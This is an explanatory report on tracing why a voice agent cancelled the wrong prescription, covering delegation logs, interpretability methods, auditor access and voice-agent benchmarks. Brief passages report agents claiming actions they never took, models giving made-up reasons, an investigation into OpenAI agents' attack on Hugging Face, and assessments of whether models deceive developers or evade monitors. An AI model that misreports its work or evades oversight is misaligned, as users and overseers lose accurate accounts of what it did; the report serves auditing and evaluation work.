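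Asking a model several times why it acted can reveal that its stated reasons change. A reason that stays the same proves little, because a model can also make things up consistently, as Nesterenko and colleagues found.

In a GPT-Live call, the model that explains an action may not be the one that chose it. The backend picks the tools, and according to LiveKit, the voice model doesn't see them. When the patient asks GPT-Live-1 why it cancelled the fifty, it can either delegate the question to the backend or explain the backend's decision itself, using the conversation and whatever the backend sent back.

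An agent's explanation can still prove a few things. If the agent mentions a relative's remark that appears in the recording but in no transcript, the remark must have reached the model as sound. An explanation can also give investigators something to test. Suppose the agent says it chose to cancel the fifty because the patient's doctor had replaced it. The pharmacy can check whether the order history contained that note, then rerun the call without it. If the agent then stops cancelling the fifty, the rerun is the evidence that the note affected its choice, and the explanation only helped the pharmacy decide what to test. Where the law entitles a patient to an explanation, the agent's unsupported account would be a poor basis for one.

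### One delegated request through GPT-Live

GPT-Live-1 passes most tool use to a text model, so its decisions should be easier to inspect than those of a single speech-to-speech model. How much easier depends on who runs the backend. In what OpenAI calls Responses delegation, OpenAI runs it, and the pharmacy's request goes through these steps:

1. The patient says, "Cancel the fifteen milligram, not the fifty." GPT-Live-1 decides to delegate, and the pharmacy's software receives an event with a delegation ID and a response ID.
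2. OpenAI's service calls the backend model with the pharmacy's instructions and tools, and adds conversation context.
3. The backend asks for the cancellation. The pharmacy's software receives the function's name, its arguments and a call ID.
4. The software checks permissions, runs the function, returns the result and tells the backend to continue.
5. The backend finishes its response, and GPT-Live-1 tells the patient the outcome in its own words.

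The software also receives events that mark the start and end of the backend's response. According to OpenAI, these events have no input field, their instructions are null, and their lists of tools and outputs are empty. If a pharmacy saved only the completion event, its record would show no output even when the response had cancelled an order. In its migration guide, OpenAI tells developers to keep each function call when it arrives, even if a later completion event shows an empty output.

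The missing instructions and tools are a minor problem because the pharmacy wrote them, though it should save every version because it can change them during a call. The missing input is a bigger problem because OpenAI's service chose the conversation context, and these events don't show the wording of the patient's request when it reached the backend. If the backend asked to cancel order 4417, the pharmacy can't tell whether the wrong dose was already in the request or the backend introduced the mistake.

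The pharmacy could narrow this down by adding an argument to its cancellation function and instructing the backend to copy the caller's request into it. Copying text is much easier for a language model than transcribing sound, so the argument would probably match what the backend had received. But the backend would still be generating the text itself, so it might tidy up the wording.

In client delegation, the pharmacy runs the backend, and the delegation event contains even less. It has an ID, a time and a few labels, but not the patient's words, and according to LiveKit it "carries no task and no arguments". The software has to reconstruct the request, and an investigator can't repeat Parloa's comparison of the transcript with the text field that preview versions passed along.

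LiveKit's sample code for client delegation looks up an order from the user's current turn, which may be unfinished. If a patient says "Cancel the fifty, sorry, the fifteen" and the delegation event arrives after "fifty", software that acts immediately will cancel the wrong order. The pharmacy could detect this error by comparing the timestamps on the event and the transcript fragments, if it kept both.

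| | Responses delegation | Client delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the backend's request | OpenAI's service | The pharmacy's software |
| Task text in the delegation event | None | None |
| Conversation context the backend received | Not in the forwarded start and end events | Complete, if the pharmacy saves its own request |
| Backend instructions and tools | Known from the pharmacy's own settings | Known from the pharmacy's own settings |
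| Tool calls | Name, arguments and ID | Whatever the pharmacy's backend records |

### How much a text backend restores

Client delegation restores most of what a cascade offers for the second half of the call. The pharmacy has the exact text its backend received and can rerun the backend on it. With Responses delegation, the pharmacy does not have to build or run a backend, but its investigators have to infer the most important part of the request.

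In both modes, a wrong cancellation can also happen even when every model understood the patient. OpenAI warns that interrupting the conversation leaves backend work running. Suppose the patient says "Cancel the fifty," and then, "Wait, no, the fifteen." GPT-Live-1 may stop talking and acknowledge the correction while the backend finishes cancelling the fifty. The order of events would show that the software ran an outdated request, but in the transcript alone this looks like a reasoning error. OpenAI advises developers to give each task a version number so that the application can recognize results from an earlier request.

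The application can also send GPT-Live-1 silent background facts, results to say aloud, and new instructions. The patient wouldn't hear a silent note such as "The fifty milligram is the discontinued dose", but it could affect what the agent says for the rest of the call. LiveKit says that text sent in these ways doesn't appear in its session history. A pharmacy that relies on that history would be missing some of the model's input, even though the pharmacy's own software wrote it.

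The text backend also leaves no evidence when GPT-Live-1 doesn't use it. According to LiveKit, a voice model without clear delegation rules may try to answer a question it has no information about. If the patient asks whether the fifteen is still active and GPT-Live-1 says yes without checking, the pharmacy has no delegation event or tool call to examine. It can establish that the agent didn't look up the order, but the reason is somewhere in the voice model's activations.

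## Reading a model's internal states, and who has the access to do it

If GPT-Live-1 heard "fifteen", that information was somewhere in its activations before the agent cancelled anything. Researchers who can record a model's activations have several ways to look for words there, but most show only what the activations contain. To find out whether the model used the information, a researcher has to change it in the activations and see whether the output changes.

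### Looking for a word between the layers

A language model passes its input vectors, from text or audio, through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to each vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at a given position by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. If $h$ is the vector at one position after one layer and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

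$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)),$$

where norm rescales the vector as the model would before its real output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence "A B C A B". The letter C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and climb to first place by the end.

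In the pharmacy case, an investigator would run the recording through the model and read its internal states at the positions where the patient names the first dose. If "fifteen" ranked far above "fifty" there, the model probably had the right word. However, the model's vocabulary may split both words into pieces, with "fif" as the first piece of each, and reading that piece alone would not distinguish them.

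The lens also works properly only if a vector halfway through the network already has the format that the output step uses. It may not, so a failure to find "fifteen" would not show that the model had missed it. The tuned lens, one of several variants in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), trains a translation from each layer's format to the final one. Reading several layers also helps, since *AudioLens* (2025) found that information about what a model hears often drops sharply at certain layers and recovers later.

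A probe doesn't depend on the output format. Nesterenko and colleagues fitted one to predict guesswork, and an investigator could fit another to predict the dose, using recordings of many people naming one dose or the other. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed by using information the model itself ignores.

### Changing the activations

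Suppose a simple model stores the dose twice, in two numbers $a$ and $b$, and picks the order to cancel from $b$ alone. A probe can read the dose perfectly from $a$, although $a$ has no effect on anything. More recordings won't reveal this, because $a$ and $b$ always agree. To find out, the investigator has to change one number without changing the other. The model still cancels the same order when only $a$ changes, but cancels the other order when $b$ changes.

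In a real network, the investigator can do this by swapping activations, a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a recording that says "Cancel the fifteen milligram, not the fifty," and save its activations.
2. Run it on a matching recording with the two doses exchanged.
3. During the second run, replace the activations at one layer and a few positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the model finish, and check which order it cancels.

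The effect is

$$P(\text{cancel the fifteen} \mid \text{activations swapped}) - P(\text{cancel the fifteen} \mid \text{activations left alone}).$$

A large effect means the swapped activations were enough to change the action. The investigator can also test whether the model needs its representation of the dose by removing the directions in the activations that predict the dose. A fair test compares this with removing the same number of random directions, since any damage might make the model worse.

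Both kinds of intervention can mislead. An edit may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, or break something other than the target. When an investigator removes one part, other parts may take over its function.

Researchers have only recently applied these methods to audio. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) copies activations from a run on the real recording into a run on silence. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) also compares audio with silence, and strengthens the audio's effect at selected layers. This raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, without retraining. The models apparently weren't fully using the information they had from the audio.

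### Whether a speech model is a cascade inside

A model that takes in speech directly could still turn it into something like a transcript internally and answer from that. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested this on four models that take in speech and answer in text.

Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the right answer. On some tasks $I(A; Y \mid T) \approx 0$, so the audio adds almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the transcript. Billa hypothesizes that on those tasks a speech model and a cascade with the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. This doesn't follow from the mathematics, because two systems can use the same information differently, so how far they agree has to be tested empirically.

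The cascade and the speech model have to use the same language model, or the comparison would mix differences in hearing with differences in reasoning. Billa therefore paired the recognition model Whisper with the language model inside each open speech model: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. The fourth speech model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, is closed, so Billa compared it with a cascade that used a different language model.

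Billa used synthesized speech for tasks that need only the words, asking the models for the topic of a news item, the sentiment of a sentence or the answer to a common-sense question. A trivia test measured only accuracy. For tasks where tone should help, the models had to recognize emotion and sarcasm in clips from television shows.

The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

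where $p_o$ is how often two systems agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. With four equally common news topics, 95% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.93. Ultravox reached that figure with its matched cascade on news topics. Two cascades with a better and a worse version of Whisper agreed with each other at 0.93 to 0.98 on these word-based tasks, so Ultravox was close to the practical ceiling on news, though not on sentiment.

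When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they also chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. In other cases both systems misheard the same word, such as "mountie" as "Amante". If such shared mishearings were common, a side transcript would be fairly good evidence of what a model like Ultravox had heard, but Billa measured how often their answers agreed and does not report how often both systems misheard the same word.

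| | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with matched cascade, news topics | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, sentiment | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Agreement, emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Agreement, sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Text a probe recovers at the first layer read | 3% | 50% |
| Text a probe recovers at the last layer read | 20% | 29% |
| Best share of lens tokens found in the transcript | 34% | 23% |
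| Sentiment accuracy, unaltered | 86.1% | 83.0% |
| Sentiment accuracy, text directions erased | 0% | 0% |
| Sentiment accuracy, random directions erased | 84.6% | 79.5% |

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade on every task in the table. On sentiment, kappa fell from 0.62 when the cascade used a mismatched language model to 0.54 when it used a matched one. Qwen2-Audio's method differed from the cascade's but was no better on sarcasm, where its accuracy was 52.8%, barely above chance.

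Billa attributes the contrast to where text forms. The vectors that Ultravox passes to its language model contain almost no readable text, and the language model builds the text up layer by layer. By the last layer, the lens gives recognizable paraphrases of the speech. Qwen2-Audio supplies its language model with fairly readable text from the start, but the text becomes less readable in the later layers, and the lens gives fragments in several languages. Qwen2-Audio's information about words is also more entangled with its information about sound.

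This fits the results, but two models are too few to confirm it, and one could equally expect the model that receives text from the start to behave more like a cascade. Training could matter as much. If a developer trains only the parts that feed the language model and leaves the language model itself unchanged, the system should behave much like a cascade. Retraining the language model on audio changes it, so it no longer quite matches the original.

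### How strong the internal evidence is

Billa also gave a separate copy of Llama the text that the lens found in Ultravox's last layer, presenting it as a transcript. On news topics, the copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's at a kappa of 0.94, even though only about a third of the lens tokens appeared in the real transcript. Agreement fell to 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on common-sense questions. A few words like "football" can identify a topic even when the lens misses a negation that reverses the sentiment. The pharmacy's problem also depends on such details, so a lens reading this rough might show that the patient wanted to cancel something, but it might also misstate the dose.

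Billa's erasure experiment shows that the model needs the text directions, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs them as a transcript of the audio. Removing the text directions cut accuracy to zero, while removing random directions did little harm on sentiment. Sentiment has two possible answers, so a model that had lost only the transcript could guess and get about half right. To score zero, the model must have stopped giving valid answers. Billa applied the erasure at nine layers on every step, including while the model wrote its reply, so the edit may have damaged its ability to write at all.

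The results for tone were different. Probes could still recover loudness and, less well, pitch from the last layer. When Billa erased both from Ultravox, accuracy fell only from 40.8% to 37.7% on emotion and from 57.2% to 53.2% on sarcasm, so the model seems to retain these cues but make little use of them. The same edit cut Qwen2-Audio's emotion accuracy by 18 points, but it also made the words in that model harder to recover, so Billa's interpretation that Qwen2-Audio partly uses tone is doubtful.

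Background voices lowered the speech models' scores more than the cascades'. With babble as loud as the speech, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the word-based tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and common-sense questions. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of that cascade on sentiment to 5.6 behind. The noise test used only two synthesized voices, so it may not predict results on a bad phone line.

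None of this establishes how a closed commercial voice model works. Billa could examine the internal states of only Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, which are small by current standards and don't generate speech. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, and Billa tested it only from outside. The study does make it plausible that a speech model can depend on something like an internal transcript, which is a reason to test for one in GPT-Live-1. Comparing GPT-Live-1's mistakes with a cascade's would be a start, but a matched cascade would need the language model inside GPT-Live-1, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture. Even if the mistakes matched perfectly, the two systems might compute their answers differently.

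### Tone that a model represents but doesn't use

A study with better controls supports the finding about tone. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used recordings of the same speaker saying the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions. They tested four open models, with eleven usable combinations of model and task.

In eight of the eleven, the logit lens could read the tone correctly from the model's late layers. For any two recordings with different tones, it ranked them the right way round between 81% and 100% of the time. Peng and Nuchged then compared how well each model named the tone in three conditions: from the transcript alone, from the transcript with a written note about the tone, and from the audio. The share of the available improvement that the audio delivered is

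$$\frac{\text{audio} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with note} - \text{transcript}}.$$

A hypothetical model that scored 40% from the transcript, 60% from the audio and 90% with the note would have recovered from the audio two-fifths of the improvement that the note gave over the transcript. In seven of the eleven combinations, the model had a readable internal signal but still did worse with the audio than with the note.

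Adding the average difference between two tones to the model's activations moved its answers in the predicted direction every time, which shows that the internal signal can influence them. But the edit pushed the model towards one label in general rather than selectively correcting its mistakes, so it does not prove that the model normally uses this signal to identify tone. The evidence is also weaker for questions and statements than for emotions, because a probe recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 of the one bit needed to tell a question from a statement.

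Some failures have a different cause. In Phi-4-Multimodal, much of the information about emotion never reached the language model. If an agent ignores the doubt in a patient's "yes", its audio encoder may have lost that doubt, or the agent may have retained it without acting on it. Only access to the model's internal states can distinguish the two.

### Words in the middle of an audio model

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* that a small set of representations in a model's middle layers carries much of its reasoning in a form that can be put into words. They read these representations with the Jacobian lens, which is more faithful than the logit lens. Their tests covered text, code and images.

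Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, looked for the same structure in Qwen3-Omni using the logit lens, which takes less compute. In their most striking case, the question was which president had to resign. When they asked the model to transcribe the clip, the transcript was garbled, but "water", "gate" and "scandal" ranked first in the logit lens output at some audio positions, and "Nixon" also appeared. A bad out-of-band transcript therefore doesn't prove that the model missed the content.

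The researchers picked that clip to illustrate the effect. In a broader test of 140 clips, they changed the sound but kept the written question and the four options the same. In the middle layers, the correct option ranked best 40.0% of the time with the real recording, 32.2% with another recording of the same category and 21.8% with silence, where chance is 25%. The sound clearly had an effect, but even with the real recording, the lens ranked a wrong option best more often than not.

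The correct answer's median rank was 2,297th in a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so someone who read only the top words would usually have missed it. The pharmacy would have an easier task because it needs to compare only two known words. However, in the clips that Fan and colleagues examined, only 4% to 30% of audio positions carried the relevant concept.

Fan and colleagues also swapped activations on ten clips that the model answered correctly with the audio and incorrectly without it. Restoring the middle layers at the audio positions brought back the right answer in nine of the ten, and restoring only the last fifth of the layers brought back none. The model had therefore used the sound before those last layers. They haven't tested tool calls, which they name as a next step, so the same readings may not show why an agent cancelled an order.

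### Turning activations into sentences

A lens gives a list of words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer ordinary questions about them. An investigator could insert the activations from the patient's sentence and ask the oracle, "Which dose did the caller want to cancel?"

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such readers for four language models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples. Training one for the smaller Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Their answers are hard to trust, however. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness among the current problems. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text, in which case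 the answer shows what the model read but nothing about its reasoning.

Researchers test an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses models fine-tuned on the word game Taboo and several oracles that differ only in which model supplied their training activations. Its subtitle refers to "concept-specific blind spots". Such a blind spot would be a serious problem for an investigator if the missing concept were the dose.

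Natural language autoencoders include another check. One model describes the activations in words, and a second must reconstruct them from the description alone. A poor reconstruction shows that the description left something out, but a good one doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate, because the two models could develop a use of words that allows accurate reconstruction while misleading a human reader.

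The oracle studies used language models on text. An oracle could in principle read audio positions, since those are vectors too. The pharmacy would first have to test one on hundreds of recordings with known doses, including some the model had demonstrably misheard.

### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can do | What it can establish about the pharmacy call |
|---|---|---|
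| Inputs and outputs | Replay the call with other words, voices or order histories | Whether a change in the input changes what the agent does |
| Token probabilities | Compare the probabilities of the two order numbers in the tool call | Whether the choice was close |
| Full reasoning text | Read what the model wrote before it acted | What reason the model gave, which may be incomplete |
| Weights and activations | Apply lenses and probes, swap or erase representations, retrain a copy | Whether the model represented "fifteen", and whether the cancellation depended on it |
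| Training records and staff | Examine data, earlier versions and internal tests | Whether the developer knew of similar errors or trained on similar calls |

Even token probabilities would help. If the model gave the wrong order number a probability of 0.52 and the right one 0.47, it was almost evenly split between them. A probability of 0.99 for the wrong number would mean the model was confident by the time it wrote the number, though either a clear mishearing or a strong expectation from the order history could produce that.

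Full access does not guarantee an answer about one call. The auditor needs the audio as the model received it, the whole context and the same version of the weights, which the vendor may have retired. Small rounding differences can change the result of a rerun. Fan and colleagues found that this made single-clip answers noisy, so they averaged over clips, which an auditor with one disputed call can't do.

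Casper and colleagues argue that AI auditors need more than black-box access, because black-box tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and so find rare failures much faster. In a voice model, one such failure could be mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" because of a faint noise. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether unwanted behavior is absent or merely suppressed, and check an explanation of the model's behavior against its actual computation.

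The case for internal access is strongest for questions about mechanism. Black-box access is enough to learn whether a model treats older voices differently, and a well-designed replay would be better evidence of that than an ambiguous lens reading. The interpretability studies above also show how easily internal evidence can lead researchers to overstate what a model does.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

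Developers have reasons to refuse outside access. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and each additional person with access adds a way to steal them. Competitors can learn training methods from internal documents. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals.

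Privacy is another objection when the evidence is a patient's call. Deleting the recording but keeping the activations would not fully protect the patient's privacy, because a tool that can reconstruct text from activations could recover some of what the patient said. An auditor could answer many questions with test calls from volunteers, but investigating a particular patient's complaint requires that patient's data.

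To address the security objection, Casper and colleagues suggested that developers could let auditors run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, have them work at a secure site, and bind them by contract. For instance, a vendor could run an agreed test on the pharmacy's recording and return only the ranks of "fifteen" and "fifty". This would reveal very little about the model, but the pharmacy would have to trust the vendor to run the test honestly unless an independent auditor watched.

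On-site work also has weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, planned a two-day visit to OpenAI to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reports that the investigation grew to six days over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. An auditor who relies on the developer for records may not notice what is missing. The two groups praised the access they eventually got, but also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

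### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst failures happen during development. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent evaluation but, according to Reuters, did not specify how to conduct it.

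The first dispute was about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, although it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

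According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, which it pays for the work and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

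OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, with full chains of thought from a handful of models, and says this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce may, however, disclose whether these restrictions affected its conclusions.

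Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

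The announced assessments concern whether models deceive or work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would catch them. Of the four, only Goodfire has an announced role centered on analyzing model internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the descriptions mentions voice models or complaints from customers. An outsider could examine the activations behind the pharmacy's disputed call only if OpenAI agreed to a separate investigation.

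## Logging, replay and testing from the outside

Without access to the activations, the pharmacy must rely on records it can make itself and on tests of the finished system. These can narrow down the cause of the wrong cancellation if investigators know which log entries record events and which are another model's inferences about them.

### What a trace records

OpenTelemetry publishes naming conventions for generative AI so that tools from different vendors can label model requests and tool calls the same way. Shared labels make logs easier to combine and search, but they don't make transcripts more accurate.

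A trace is most useful for diagnosing timing faults. *One Pepper, Every Door* (Hutchison, 2026) describes building the voice features of Pepper, a personal assistant that runs on Google's Gemini Live API. For each call, Pepper logs a trace of the request, every tool call and its result, the model's reasoning and the reply. On a phone's loudspeaker, Pepper kept stopping just after it began to answer. The trace of a later test call showed that the first two answers had broken off after about 25 milliseconds, although Hutchison had said nothing. Pepper had been reacting to its own voice from the speaker, and muting the microphone between questions fixed the problem.

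Hutchison also routed every call through Pepper's server. A direct connection from the user's device to Google would have been faster, but the tool calls would have arrived on the device, bypassing the server's policy checks. A pharmacy that let its app connect directly could lose part of its log for the same reason.

The table separates direct records from inferences.

| Log entry | Kind of evidence | Main limitation |
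|---|---|---|
| Sound at one point in the system | Direct record | The sound may differ elsewhere on the line |
| Tool name, arguments and result | Direct record | The reason for the choice is missing |
| State of the order database | Direct record | It gives the outcome but not the cause |
| Event times | Direct record | Machines' clocks differ, and networks add delays |
| Model name | Direct record | The vendor may change the model behind the name |
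| Transcript | Inference by a model | The responding model may have heard something else |
| Start and end of a turn | Inference by software or a model | Frameworks use different rules |
| Sentiment or quality score | Inference by a model | The result depends on the judge, its instructions and its input |

Scores that software calculates can be wrong too. OpenAI published a sample run with its guide to evaluating GPT-Live. The scoring software gave the agent a response rate of 75% because it had counted the caller's goodbye as two of the four opportunities to respond, and the agent had answered the goodbye once. OpenAI advises developers to check such scores against the recording.

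### Judging a recorded call

A business with thousands of calls can't listen to all of them, so it needs software to grade at least some. Ordinary code can check facts. In Microsoft's example of a refund agent, code can verify that a refund record exists and that the agent didn't just promise one. For qualities such as empathy, Microsoft suggests using a language model as a judge, which handles ambiguity better than code but is less predictable.

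Many of these judges work from text. Microsoft says its test harness for Voice Live, a service for voice agents, sends recordings to the agent, collects transcriptions and responses, and scores the results with evaluators from its Foundry platform. Businesses using Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, can evaluate spoken conversations "through their text representations", according to a notice reposted in D365 Hub's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. This avoids the work of handling audio. But the pharmacy's log shows a request to cancel the fifty followed by that cancellation, so a judge that read it could reasonably give the agent a perfect score.

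For one set of GPT-Live safety tests, OpenAI took recordings from users who had agreed to share them, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and graded it. The system card doesn't specify whether the model received the recording or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test couldn't reveal a dangerous mishearing or a failure to notice distress in a voice. OpenAI did test the model on sound in other ways, using synthesized spoken prompts and testers who tried audio distortions and childlike voices. However, the set drawn from real users has more of the ambiguous cases and long conversations that OpenAI considers typical of actual use.

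A judge that takes in audio could catch errors that a text judge misses. It would receive the recording, a list of criteria and perhaps the tool log, and write a score with reasons. From the pharmacy's recording, it could detect that the patient said "fifteen" and the agent cancelled the fifty. But such a judge is also a speech model and can mishear the same word. It may also favor text over audio, as the models in several conflict tests did, so if it gets the faulty transcript with the recording, it may follow the transcript. The pharmacy should therefore have the judge write down the dose from the recording before giving it the log.

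Evidence on how well audio judges agree with people seems scarce. Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge*, a benchmark of 452 recorded conversations, reports high agreement between its automated judge and human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.87 on 1,712 yes-or-no criteria. But the judge was o4-mini, which works from text and images, so the figure presumably reflects agreement about what a reply contained, not how anything sounded.

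A judge can also agree with human reviewers on nearly every call and still miss every serious error. Suppose the reviewers find a wrong dose in 20 of 1,000 calls and the judge passes all 1,000. They agree on 98% of the calls, but kappa is zero because the judge would have agreed just as often by passing every call without listening to it. A better test would use a set of calls in which half contain a wrong dose.

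### From scripted speech to simulated callers

Judges grade calls that have already happened. To find errors before patients do, the pharmacy needs test calls, and OpenAI divides these into three stages that it calls crawl, walk and run. The agent, backend and tools stay the same throughout, and only the caller changes:

1. In the crawl stage, software turns a written request into synthetic speech and sends it to the agent. The test is easy to repeat, so it suits checking whether a new prompt has broken something.
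2. In the walk stage, the request comes from a saved recording, preferably of a real person. Developers without suitable recordings can add noise, echo, telephone filtering or gaps to synthetic ones.
3. In the run stage, another GPT-Live model plays a caller with a private goal. Both sides can speak at once, and the caller can change its mind or interrupt.

In OpenAI's running example, a caller asks a restaurant for a table on August 7 and immediately corrects the date to August 6. To pass, the agent has to create exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the booking succeeds.

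The simulated caller uses the same voice model as the agent, so the two may mishear the same words. If that model tends to confuse "fifteen" and "fifty", the caller may accept a wrong confirmation that a person would have corrected. The check on the final state would still catch the wrong order.

One successful run proves little, so OpenAI recommends running each important scenario several times. A strict way to score the repeats is Pass^k, the probability that all $k$ runs of a scenario succeed, which *DuplexWorld* (2026) traces to a 2024 benchmark for text agents. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

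$$\text{Pass}^k = p^k.$$

An agent that handles a cancellation correctly 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without a mistake.

### How often voice agents complete the task

Researchers can also use simulated callers to measure how much worse agents perform when a task moves from text to speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) did this with 278 customer service tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms. Most of the team works at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. An agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer the right information.

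GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% when callers had clear American voices and never interrupted, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise, gaps in the sound and interruptions. Hearing is probably not the main reason the voice models did worse than GPT-5, because GPT-4.1, a text model without reasoning, completed only 54%, and the best voice model came within three points of that on clean audio.

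Some of the losses were specific to one vendor. In the retail tasks, adding accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and that of Google's by only one. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are a rough guide to how real callers would fare.

Results also varied between identical tests. OpenAI's model completed 71% of the retail tasks on clean audio in the main results but averaged 67.5% over two runs, which implies about 64% in the other run.

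Two raters then examined 91 failed calls. The calls came from tasks that text models could do but most voice models failed on clean audio, and from tasks that most voice models could do on clean audio but not under realistic conditions. For each call, the raters labeled the first critical error and decided whether the agent or the simulated caller had made it. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

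| First critical error | Tasks failed on clean audio | Tasks failed only on realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: logical error | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: transcription error | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: made-up information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: unresponsive or out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Agents made the first critical error in 79% of the failures in one group and 90% in the other. Names and email addresses caused the most trouble, even when callers spelled them letter by letter. Some agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't. For example, one said it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't made any tool call.

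These numbers don't show that a logical error is slightly more likely than a mishearing in the pharmacy call. The raters could only study the agents from outside, and their definition of a logical error includes cancelling the wrong item. If an agent misheard "fifteen" as "fifty" and cancelled the wrong item without repeating the dose, a rater could easily have called it a logical error.

The cause can also come well before the mistake. According to the abstract of Ray's December QCon AI talk, *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), small distortions lead to wrong tool calls several turns later, and a single bad transcription is rarely the cause of a failure. An investigator who checked only the sentence before the cancellation could miss these distortions.

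The test also can't detect some errors in the agent's speech, because the simulated caller reads the agent's transcript instead of listening. If the voice dropped a zero that was in the transcript, the caller would still read the zero. The raters found the agents' speech intelligible in all 91 calls, but that doesn't rule out such errors, because speech can be intelligible and still contain a wrong digit.

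Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports a best voice result of 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1 first at 79.9%, followed by GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra as its backend) at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%.

These scores are only roughly comparable. The GPT-Live-1 result comes from a single trial. According to the leaderboard's Chinese version, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the test is now τ-Voice 2.0, and GPT-Live-1 faced a different simulated caller and received extra instructions on delegating. Sierra's 67% was for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which Artificial Analysis scored at 52.1%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Because the two testers' scores for the same model differ by about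 15 points, a small lead on either list is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

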